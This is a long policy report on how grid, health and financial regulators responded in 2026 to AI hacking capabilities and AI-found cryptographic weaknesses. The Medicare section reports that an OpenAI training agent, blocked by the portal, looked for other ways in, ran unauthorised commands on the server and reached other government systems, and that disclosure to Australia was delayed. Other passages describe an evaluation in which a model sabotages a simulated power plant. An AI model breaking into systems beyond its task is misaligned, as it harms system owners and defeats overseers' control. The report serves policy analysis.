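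This has happened many times. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) report in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that a fault on a Virginia transmission line in July 2024 led data centres connected through 25 substations to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Texas has had more than 25 incidents in which the grid lost between 100 and 450 megawatts of such demand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), planning studies had not predicted the losses NERC has analysed since 2022.

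NERC set up a task force in August 2024 and published a review of the Virginia incident the following January. In September 2025 it sent a Level 2 alert, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. NERC issued the Level 3 alert on 4 May 2026. It was only the third in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

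The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), contains seven essential actions:

- Collect detailed electrical data from data centres and model them separately from other industrial customers.
- Study how much more of this demand an area can take, and what would happen if a lot of it disappeared at once.
- Review a site again when it grows, changes its equipment or switches to a different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
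- Test new sites before they start normal operation.
- Adjust protective equipment so that ordinary faults do not disconnect data centres.
- Install devices that record what a data centre does during a disturbance.
- Set up direct communication between grid operators and data centres.

NERC sent the alert to grid companies because data centres were not registered with it and it had no direct authority over them. Bank supervisors likewise lack direct authority over AI developers. The companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer a questionnaire by 3 August. For each action in the alert that applied to them, they had to say whether they already did it and, if not, whether they planned to start in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. A company with no plans had to explain why.

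The alert states clearly that the actions themselves are not mandatory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. In July, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) made this less clear by describing them as actions that companies "must implement".

On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to file new mandatory standards by 31 December 2026, along with criteria for deciding which data centres must register, and to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already set itself similar deadlines, but FERC made them binding. FERC did not tell NERC what the standards should contain. Once they are in force, a registered data centre that breaks them could face a penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day.

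Six days after the order, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid, about two and a half times as much as in 2024. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. PJM began considering its own "ride-through" rules, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

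NERC's standards passed the final industry vote by mid-October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft registration criteria in the spring had set thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, so the later version would leave out some smaller sites. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November.

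None of this was a response to Mythos, despite the timing. NERC began working on the problem more than a year and a half before April 2026. It also had measurements of how much demand had disappeared, where and how fast, while the case for action on hacking rested on laboratory tests and forecasts. Ball had testified in December 2025 that no loss of power to customers in North America could so far be attributed to a cyberattack.

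### Do grid standards take too long?

Before FERC's July order, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that the grid could not wait for NERC's usual process. It expected no enforceable duties on data centres before 2028, while AI hacking capabilities were doubling about every five months. Chinese models and models that anyone can download were, on average, only a few months behind the best.

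According to IFP, hacking also makes the problem of vanishing demand worse. An attacker who took over a data centre's load-management software could repeatedly switch huge amounts of demand off and on to destabilise the grid. NERC's task force had described a scenario of this kind. A rule requiring data centres to stay connected when the voltage dips would not stop such an attacker.

IFP's best evidence that AI could help with such an attack is an AI Security Institute test called "Cooling Tower", in which a model must disrupt a simulated power plant. The model has to break into an operator's control screen, work out a proprietary protocol and then manipulate the controllers for pumps and valves. As of March, the best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps. In May, a version of Mythos completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts. IFP conceded that this did not prove an attacker with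 Mythos could take over a secure power plant, but it was a big improvement in a short time.

The timeline for the data-centre standards supports IFP's complaint about speed. If the standards take effect in 2028, at least three and a half years will have passed since the Virginia incident, even though NERC had good measurements and FERC wanted quick action. The first standards were also unlikely to cover security. According to IFP, the drafting team's priorities in May included neither cyber nor physical security, and the Texas grid operator had suggested leaving security for a second phase. FERC could have told NERC in July to include it, but did not.

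At IFP's rate, AI hacking capabilities would double about four times between the Mythos announcement and the start of 2028, a sixteenfold increase, but a model that scores sixteen times higher on a hacking test does not make a blackout sixteen times more likely. There is stronger evidence for the forecast that such models would spread within months. Anthropic put one on general sale in June, with safeguards, nine weeks after announcing Mythos.

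Ball's testimony contains the best case for NERC's approach, although it predates Mythos. In this view, standards provide a common foundation, and information sharing addresses fast-changing threats. A general duty to patch does not become obsolete when a better model comes out, and E-ISAC can tell utilities within hours which flaw to patch first. If this works, NERC can take the time to get the engineering right in its standards.

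This argument has two weaknesses. First, IFP cites a January 2026 review in which NERC itself concluded that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now falls outside the stricter categories of the CIP standards. Second, information sharing is voluntary, and a warning alone does not fix a flaw. Coe made a similar point to S&P Global, saying that the industry and the government would have to produce and install fixes as quickly as the new models find flaws.

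IFP proposed that FERC let data centres connect to the grid faster if they agreed to reduce their consumption when necessary and met security conditions. The conditions included patching procedures, separate networks for control systems, prompt incident reports and regular outside checks. This arrangement could take effect at least a year before NERC's standards, and developers would have a good reason to accept it, since many are waiting for a connection. But it would cover only data centres that chose the faster route, not existing power stations and substations, and IFP acknowledged that most of the systems an attacker could target were outside FERC's authority.

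IFP is right that standards alone are too slow, but NERC could use its alerts to find out where the existing grid is most exposed. With a Level 2 alert, it could ask every registered company how many days it takes to install an urgent patch, which important systems it cannot patch, and how it protects them. NERC could do this without a new standard or board approval, and it has just sent grid companies a similar questionnaire about data centres. It does not appear to have publicly asked them these questions about Mythos.

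## How did health regulators respond?

An industry body, not a regulator, gave hospitals a detailed warning about Mythos on 12 May 2026, 35 days after the announcement. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, published a paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper does not cover AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. In September, Australians learned that an OpenAI model had broken into a government health website in June and that the company had taken 84 days to tell their government.

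This account does not cover any response to Mythos by the US health department, NHS England, the UK and EU medicines and device regulators, or the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which the American health industry works with the government on security. It also does not cover whether the FDA privately warned manufacturers. Any of these bodies may have acted.

### Regulating one product at a time

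The FDA mostly deals with one product at a time, whereas a bank supervisor is responsible for the whole bank and therefore concerned with any threat to it. Before selling a new device that carries any real risk, the manufacturer has to tell the FDA what the device is for and provide evidence that it is safe and works for that purpose. Once the device is on sale, the FDA watches for reports of injuries and malfunctions.

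A general-purpose AI model comes under medical device rules only when someone sells it for a medical use. If a company builds a tool on such a model and markets it for spotting skin cancer, the tool is a medical device, and the FDA can ask for proof that it works. But the FDA has no medical product to review when someone shows the underlying model a photo of a mole, even though the model may give the same answer.

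Mythos was further still from the FDA's usual work. If an attacker used it to shut down a ventilator, the only medical device involved would be the ventilator. The FDA could question the ventilator's manufacturer about the flaw, but it has no such hold over Anthropic, and it does not supervise the hospital that has to install the patch. (Laboratories' warnings that models could help somebody make a biological weapon are a more obvious concern for health authorities.)

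### The FDA's 26 questions

The FDA's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use models to produce text, images or other content. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA was asking questions before the products arrived. The agency had been considering the subject since an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

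Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in five groups:

- Risk: the FDA outlined a way to rate devices on two scales, which could determine how much it expects from each manufacturer.
- Testing before sale: it suggested assessing a device's competence roughly as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use.
- Monitoring after sale: it wanted ideas for checks that become stricter as the risk grows. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that these could include watching the underlying model for declining performance and invented answers.
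- Information from AI developers: it asked whether they should be able to file confidential details of their models with the FDA.
- Agents: it asked whether a system that takes several steps by itself, uses outside tools and leaves less room for human review needs extra scrutiny.

Several of these questions concern AI models that change after a manufacturer has tested the device built on them. If a manufacturer tested its diagnostic tool in March and the AI company updated the underlying model in June, the tool could give different answers even though its manufacturer had changed nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

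The confidential files might help by giving the FDA a direct link to AI developers. HLTH (2026) reports that they could cover a model's training methods, known limitations, safety measures and results on healthcare tests. Several manufacturers could then refer to the same file. But filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe. The files are meant to make device reviews easier, and would not necessarily alert the FDA to a model that had become good at breaking into hospital systems.

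The paper recommends no measures, so it is less demanding than even a mild advisory. The FDA described it as neither draft nor final guidance and left open whether the approaches in it would need new legal powers. The public had until 19 October to comment, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) sent its recommendations that day. Such a consultation is a sensible way to prepare for products that do not exist yet, but the paper contains no steps that a hospital worried about Mythos could take.

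### Why medical devices are hard to patch

The FDA's work on device security is more relevant. Earlier in 2026 it updated its guidance on the cybersecurity information manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), the FDA recommends that manufacturers examine a device from an attacker's point of view, build in controls such as authentication and logging, and tell users about the remaining risks. It also wants them to consider "updatability and patchability", because a device that can't be updated will keep its flaws for as long as a hospital uses it.

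The guidance is not binding, but the FDA meant it to help companies meet existing legal duties. The lawyers' summary does not mention AI, but as in banking, the advice applies to AI-assisted attacks as much as to any others. Its main limitation is that it covers devices that manufacturers want to start selling, while hospitals use many older ones. The FDA has separate guidance for devices already on sale.

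Hospitals generally can't repair a device's software themselves. When somebody finds a flaw in a shared component, the manufacturer has to work out which of its devices use that component. Then it has to produce a fix and make sure that, for example, an infusion pump still delivers the right dose. The hospital can install the patch only after that, and it may have to take the pump out of use to do so.

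Suppose a hospital owns 300 pumps of one model and patients are using 250 of them at any time. Staff can patch only the 50 idle pumps at once, so they need at least six rounds and have to track which pumps are done, which is tedious but possible. A hospital with only one MRI scanner has to postpone scans or wait for a quiet night. These arrangements may work for one urgent patch every few months, but not for one every week.

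Rushing out a patch is also more dangerous in health care than in most industries. If a bad patch takes down a bank's payment system, the bank can often reverse the damage later, but a patient whose ventilator stops can't wait. Unpatched devices are also harder to isolate, because many have to send results to patients' records.

Denise Anderson runs the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), the health industry's counterpart to FS-ISAC and E-ISAC. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, she said that security teams would need to patch faster and plan to take devices offline to do it. She thought outside suppliers and old systems would always be the biggest risks.

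Robert Eardley, the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, expected hospitals to need fully automated testing to keep up with continuous updates, according to *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article in the trade publication Becker's. Automation should help with ordinary computers, because a hospital can test their software on a spare machine. Testing whether a patched device still works properly at a bedside is harder to automate.

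### What hospitals heard about Mythos

On 12 May, Health-ISAC issued a warning, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), based on joint research with Quest Diagnostics, which runs medical laboratories. Health-ISAC labelled the bulletin for unrestricted sharing, so small hospitals could read it without being members. Besides the abilities Anthropic had announced, the bulletin warns that Mythos lets non-experts carry out complex attacks. Becker's *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* adds that people with limited security training had used Mythos to produce working exploits overnight.

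Health-ISAC compared Mythos to Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, programs that security professionals use to test defences and that criminals have adopted for real attacks. The comparison is useful to hospital security staff, who have had to deal with both programs. It fits less well when it comes to who can use the tools, because Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer, while a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike works for whoever has it. The comparison will become closer once anyone can download a model with similar capabilities.

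In the bulletin, Health-ISAC also forecast that Chinese companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that models without effective restrictions would spread across the internet by the middle or end of 2026. Fable 5 went on sale four weeks after the bulletin, but it had safeguards, so it only partly fulfilled the second forecast.

In another Health-ISAC post, *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, the group's security chief, Weiss, worries less about an increase in break-ins than about fast, coordinated outages across a wide area. A hospital whose systems fail can normally send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals. If those hospitals run the same software and the same attack has hit them too, patients have to travel much further, and the delay can worsen the outcome of a stroke or heart attack.

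Health-ISAC and the AHA, a trade association, can't require hospitals to do anything or inspect them afterwards. On 1 June AHA (2026) publicised a guide to governing AI securely, which is mainly useful for AI that hospitals install themselves. In November the AHA also passed on warnings from federal security agencies, rather than from health regulators. One was an FBI report of 13 November on attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent.

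Hospitals also wanted access to the model itself. After Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to healthcare on 2 June, health-system leaders told Becker's they were encouraged, according to Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Action | Who acted | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | Updated FDA guidance on device security | Regulator | Security of new devices |
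| 12 May | Health-ISAC bulletin | Industry | Mythos |
| 1 June | AHA notice of a guide | Industry | Secure use of AI |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing extended to healthcare | AI developer | Defensive access to Mythos |
| 18 August | FDA discussion paper | Regulator | Devices that use generative AI |
| 19 October | AHA recommendations to the FDA | Industry | Devices that use generative AI |

Neither of the two regulatory actions in the table was a response to Mythos. The most useful advice for a hospital in May came from Health-ISAC, nine days before New York's financial regulator wrote to its firms.

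### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June an AI model broke into a health website without anyone asking it to. The website publishes statistics on matters such as medical spending. It belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

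OpenAI was training an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. It had assigned the model, working as an agent, to use the internet to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare portal.

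The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent looked for other ways in. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or left itself a way back in.

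Richard Marles, the acting prime minister when the breach was disclosed, called the breach's impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, as Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports. OpenAI's agent had also reached three other Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

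Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in in June. The company found it while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a search it began after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September.

OpenAI then emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the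 company had offered a briefing in its first message.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the break-in on 24 September. In his *Press conference* (2026), he objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said that Altman had not mentioned the break-in.

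### Who should have known, and when?

OpenAI documented what its agent had done about 55 days after the break-in and sent the email 29 days later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. The public announcement came another five days later, 98 days after the break-in.

A reporting deadline would have helped with only part of this. If Australian law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived in mid-August, about 26 days earlier. But no law can make a company report something it hasn't noticed, so the first 55 days depended on how closely OpenAI watched its models. The content of the report also matters, because an email about a vulnerability looks like a routine tip, while one saying that OpenAI's model had broken into the server might have reached the minister the same day.

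The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising a new kind of incident. The security staff treated the email as a flaw to fix, which was correct but incomplete. They did not know early on whether the incident was new, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications.

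Health regulators were barely involved. Albanese's list of taskforce members included cybersecurity and AI bodies and Services Australia, but not the health department or the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. That was reasonable for an incident involving a website of spending statistics. Leaving them out would be a serious omission if an agent got into a hospital's network, because someone would have to decide within hours which machines were still safe to use on patients. A cyber agency can find the intruder, but it needs medical advice to make that decision.

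On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which could also help warn other sectors. Another was to examine options for making it a crime to fail to prevent AI safety incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). There is no reporting duty yet, nor a start date for one (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Meanwhile, companies decide for themselves what to disclose and when (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

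## Do regulators react to capabilities other than hacking?

British financial regulators reacted within days when AI companies found new weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic published some of these findings on 30 November 2026. The head of the UK's banking regulator raised the subject in Parliament the next day, and the day after that the Bank of England reportedly told lenders to upgrade their encryption faster. But cryptography is close to hacking, and the same people at a bank often deal with both. A harder test would be how regulators responded to AI companies' warnings in 2025 that their models might help somebody make a biological weapon, but that is much less clear.

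### What Anthropic published

Most of the encryption that protects websites and payments relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, for example, uses the product of two huge prime numbers, which a computer can multiply instantly but would take impossibly long to recover from the result. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation with the same property. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could reverse both. No such computer exists yet, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one does.

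Post-quantum cryptography relies on math problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points. On graph paper, anyone can see which grid point is nearest to a pencil mark, but in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, finding the nearest point is extremely hard without secret information about the grid. The lattices in these standards have extra structure that keeps the keys short, but an attacker could potentially exploit it.

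*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude produced the results in Anthropic's four papers. One paper describes new ways a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

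Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Because the attack is on the encryption that banks are supposed to adopt in place of their older encryption, a careless reader could take this message as a reason to delay the switch.

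Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, had already reported that work with Mythos led to an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its research.

### What the companies told the US government

On 2 December, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, all US agencies, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on the NSA website, they judged that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the AI companies or the affected methods. They said that communications, financial services, energy and healthcare companies were responsible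 for providing secure services, and promised to work with them more closely.

The NSA told owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. According to Matishak and Martin, the guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some commonly used to secure websites and sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the faster switch, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

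It was unclear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was separate. He described it as new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

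NIST, which sets the civilian standards, also responded on 3 December, saying that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, but named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's stated confidence does not seem to cover the private discoveries.

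Because the details were secret, others had to guess what the discovery was, and Soghoian collected several unconfirmed theories. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on common elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Whether an attack needs a quantum computer matters to a bank, because one that works on ordinary computers could become practical long before anyone builds a powerful quantum computer.

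### What financial regulators told banks

Katharine Braddick runs the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. On 1 December she told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about the recent research. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reports that regulators were urging firms to make contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography. This was a sensible response to Anthropic's papers in particular, because a bank that moves everything to lattice methods needs an alternative in case somebody finds a better attack on those methods. The NCSC recommends "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that a firm can change encryption methods without redesigning everything.

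On 2 December the Bank of England held the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, a group of regulators and senior people from financial firms and infrastructure providers. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reports that the Bank raised the switch to quantum-resistant encryption at the meeting. According to The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026), two unnamed people told Reuters that lenders heard they had to move faster than under earlier timelines, which had given them years.

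The response was quick partly because the council's meeting was already scheduled, as the April Treasury meeting had been. Braddick had told the committee about the council's meeting the day before it took place, so the Bank did not call it in response to the American announcement. The Bank was also already worried about the subject. Early on 30 November, Clancy (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable. Rumours of an AI breakthrough in cryptography had been circulating for two weeks, so the Bank may have had them in mind.

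British banks heard slightly different advice about how fast to move to post-quantum cryptography. After Anthropic's papers, the NCSC told organisations to continue on its existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). After the American advisory, it called for urgent action, but still in line with those timelines. A bank can satisfy both the NCSC and the Bank of England by treating the NCSC's dates as deadlines and trying to beat them. This would be easier if the Bank of England published its own dates.

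The Swiss financial regulator FINMA told firms on 3 December to plan their migration in advance, citing its own survey, which had found financial institutions without action plans or concrete strategies. On the same day, Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board, which sets global standards for financial regulation, admitted that it was "not obvious or clear" how regulators would develop the tools they needed. According to *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, one reason he gave was that making banks hold more capital, a standard protection against losses, was not necessarily the right tool against cyberattacks. Another was that governments treat decryption as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do.

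The American bank regulators' position is less clear. On 4 December, Sexton (2026), in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*, asked whether the Fed would echo the warnings from abroad when it met the following week. This suggests that the Fed had not yet done so prominently, but it doesn't show that American bank regulators had been silent.

This account does not cover how telecom, energy or health regulators responded to the discoveries, or their plans for post-quantum migration. Even a thorough search up to 5 December that found nothing would be weak evidence of inaction, because the American announcement had come only three days earlier.

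### The plans they already had

Changing its encryption is harder for a bank than installing a patch. The bank first has to find every place where it uses cryptography, including its suppliers' software and its connections to other banks. Then it has to coordinate the upgrades with these other firms, because two banks can exchange messages only if both their systems support the method that protects them. It also has to keep payments running throughout.

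The right order depends on what the encryption protects. Suppose a bank sends a customer's file in 2034 using an old method, and the contents must stay confidential for 15 years. An attacker who records the file has until 2049 to break the encryption and still learn something valuable. By contrast, the bank checks the digital signature on an ordinary payment within seconds, so a forgery made years later can't change that payment. Secrecy is therefore more urgent if the attack needs a future quantum computer. If an ordinary computer is enough, a criminal might forge signatures much sooner.

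Several authorities had asked for migration before the December announcements:

| Set by | Applies to | What, by when |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | UK organisations | Assessment and plans by 2028, priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Mainly federal agencies | For the most important systems, new key methods by 2030 and signatures by 2031; everything by 2035 |
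| Saudi central bank | Saudi banks | Inventory of cryptography by 31 December 2026 |
| ECB | Significant euro-area banks | Start now; no completion date |

The two complete timetables come from a cybersecurity agency and the White House, neither of which is a sector regulator. The Saudi central bank's request that banks inventory their encryption is narrower, but it is more useful for the coming months because a bank can't replace encryption it doesn't know it has. Ivezic (2026) warns in *SAMA Quantum Circular* that banks will miss some of their encryption if they compile these inventories by interviewing staff.

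The ECB's request was part of its July letter about AI-enabled attacks. Buch wrote that adopting post-quantum cryptography "must start now" and promised a separate letter on the subject "in due course". It is unclear whether the ECB had sent it by early December. Buch attributed this danger to advances in quantum computing, so the planned letter was not a response to AI's mathematical abilities. An AI discovery could still change what the ECB should ask for in the letter, especially if the older methods turn out to be vulnerable sooner.

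*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from October, identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements. But banks lack the information to decide which of the old methods to replace first, and the few people who have it can't share it. A hasty switch could also cause outages, as hasty patching could. Soghoian worries about an upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

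### The biological warnings of 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. OpenAI took a similar precaution on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It applied the safeguards it had designed for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so.

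This comparison does not cover what health and medicines regulators said about these announcements, so it is not evidence that they were silent. They may have issued advice or discussed the danger privately with the companies and security agencies.

Health regulators would have found it harder to act than a bank supervisor did in December 2026. The FDA regulates one medical product at a time, and a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen is not a medical product. A medicines regulator could prepare to approve vaccines and treatments quickly, and a public health agency could ask hospitals and laboratories to report unusual infections sooner, but neither could send hospitals a fix for an unknown disease. Some of the best opportunities to prevent an attack are outside these agencies, for example at companies that make DNA to order and can check orders for dangerous sequences.

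AI companies could also do more about this danger than about hacking. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a would-be attacker has to find the information elsewhere. Safeguards can reduce hacking too, but a bank or its supplier still has to fix the flaws in the bank's software. A health regulator might therefore reasonably have left the immediate response to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. That would be a worse choice once anyone could download a model with the same knowledge and remove its safeguards.

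### Why cryptography was easier to act on

Four things could explain why a regulator acts on one capability and not another: it is clearly responsible for the risk, it knows which firms to contact, it knows a remedy, and it has existing rules to invoke. Bank supervisors had all four in December, because they are responsible for keeping banks running, have a list of firms to write to, could point to published replacement standards, and already require firms to manage technology risks. A medicines regulator had much less to work with in 2025, since a list of hospitals or drug companies would not identify the people who might misuse a chatbot.

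For cryptography, having a known remedy seems to have mattered most. Before 30 November, the Bank of England, the ECB and the Saudi central bank were all already asking for preparation, and most of the December advice was to carry out the same plan faster. The regulators could give this advice without understanding the secret discovery. The main addition was a request for contingency plans in case the remedy failed.

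But these four advantages don't guarantee a response. NERC had much the same advantages in April, yet it does not appear to have published anything about Mythos. It issued its strongest alert for data centres, over which it had no direct authority, perhaps because it had repeatedly measured the trouble they caused. Financial regulators, however, acted on cryptography without any reported attack or technical details, so regulators can act without such measurements.

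The advantages also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Bank supervisors had all four for both hacking and cryptography, while medicines regulators lacked most of them for biological weapons. Even if a search found that every medicines regulator had ignored the 2025 announcements, it would not show whether the cause was the lack of a remedy, the lack of firms to write to, or a belief that someone else was responsible for the danger.

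## Can sector regulators give early warning?

Sector regulators learned about Mythos from others, mainly Anthropic and the British government's AI testers, and there is no evidence that any regulator spotted the danger first. They could still give early warning by reaching firms that had missed the news, or by telling firms something more useful than the news.

### How the news travelled

Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about its new model before announcing it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March, nine days before the announcement, that the company thought the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

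A bank's security chief who read the business press could therefore have known the model's name, and the main reason to worry about it, nine days before the Treasury meeting. No sector regulator appears to have written to firms in that time. Supervisors had a reasonable excuse for waiting, since a leaked draft is weak evidence and firms might ignore the next warning if this one proved false. Officials whom Anthropic had briefed directly had less of an excuse, but it is unclear whether they included anyone from the Treasury or the Fed in March.

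Anthropic's early briefings of US officials included discussions with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, according to a company official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026).

Despite a briefing, CISA still could not use Mythos two weeks after the announcement, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Critical infrastructure companies have often relied on CISA to warn them about threats and help them decide which to address first. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) adds that CISA would normally have taken a leading role, but the administration had cut its staff and budget. Mythos was also an awkward subject for officials while the government was fighting Anthropic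 in court.

Banks also heard the news through a meeting with the Treasury secretary. Water and power companies had no publicly known meeting of this kind with a cabinet secretary, which may partly explain why the record for finance is so much fuller than for the other sectors.

Anthropic later briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Chief information officers look after their agencies' own computers, so these briefings may not have reached the staff who supervise companies.

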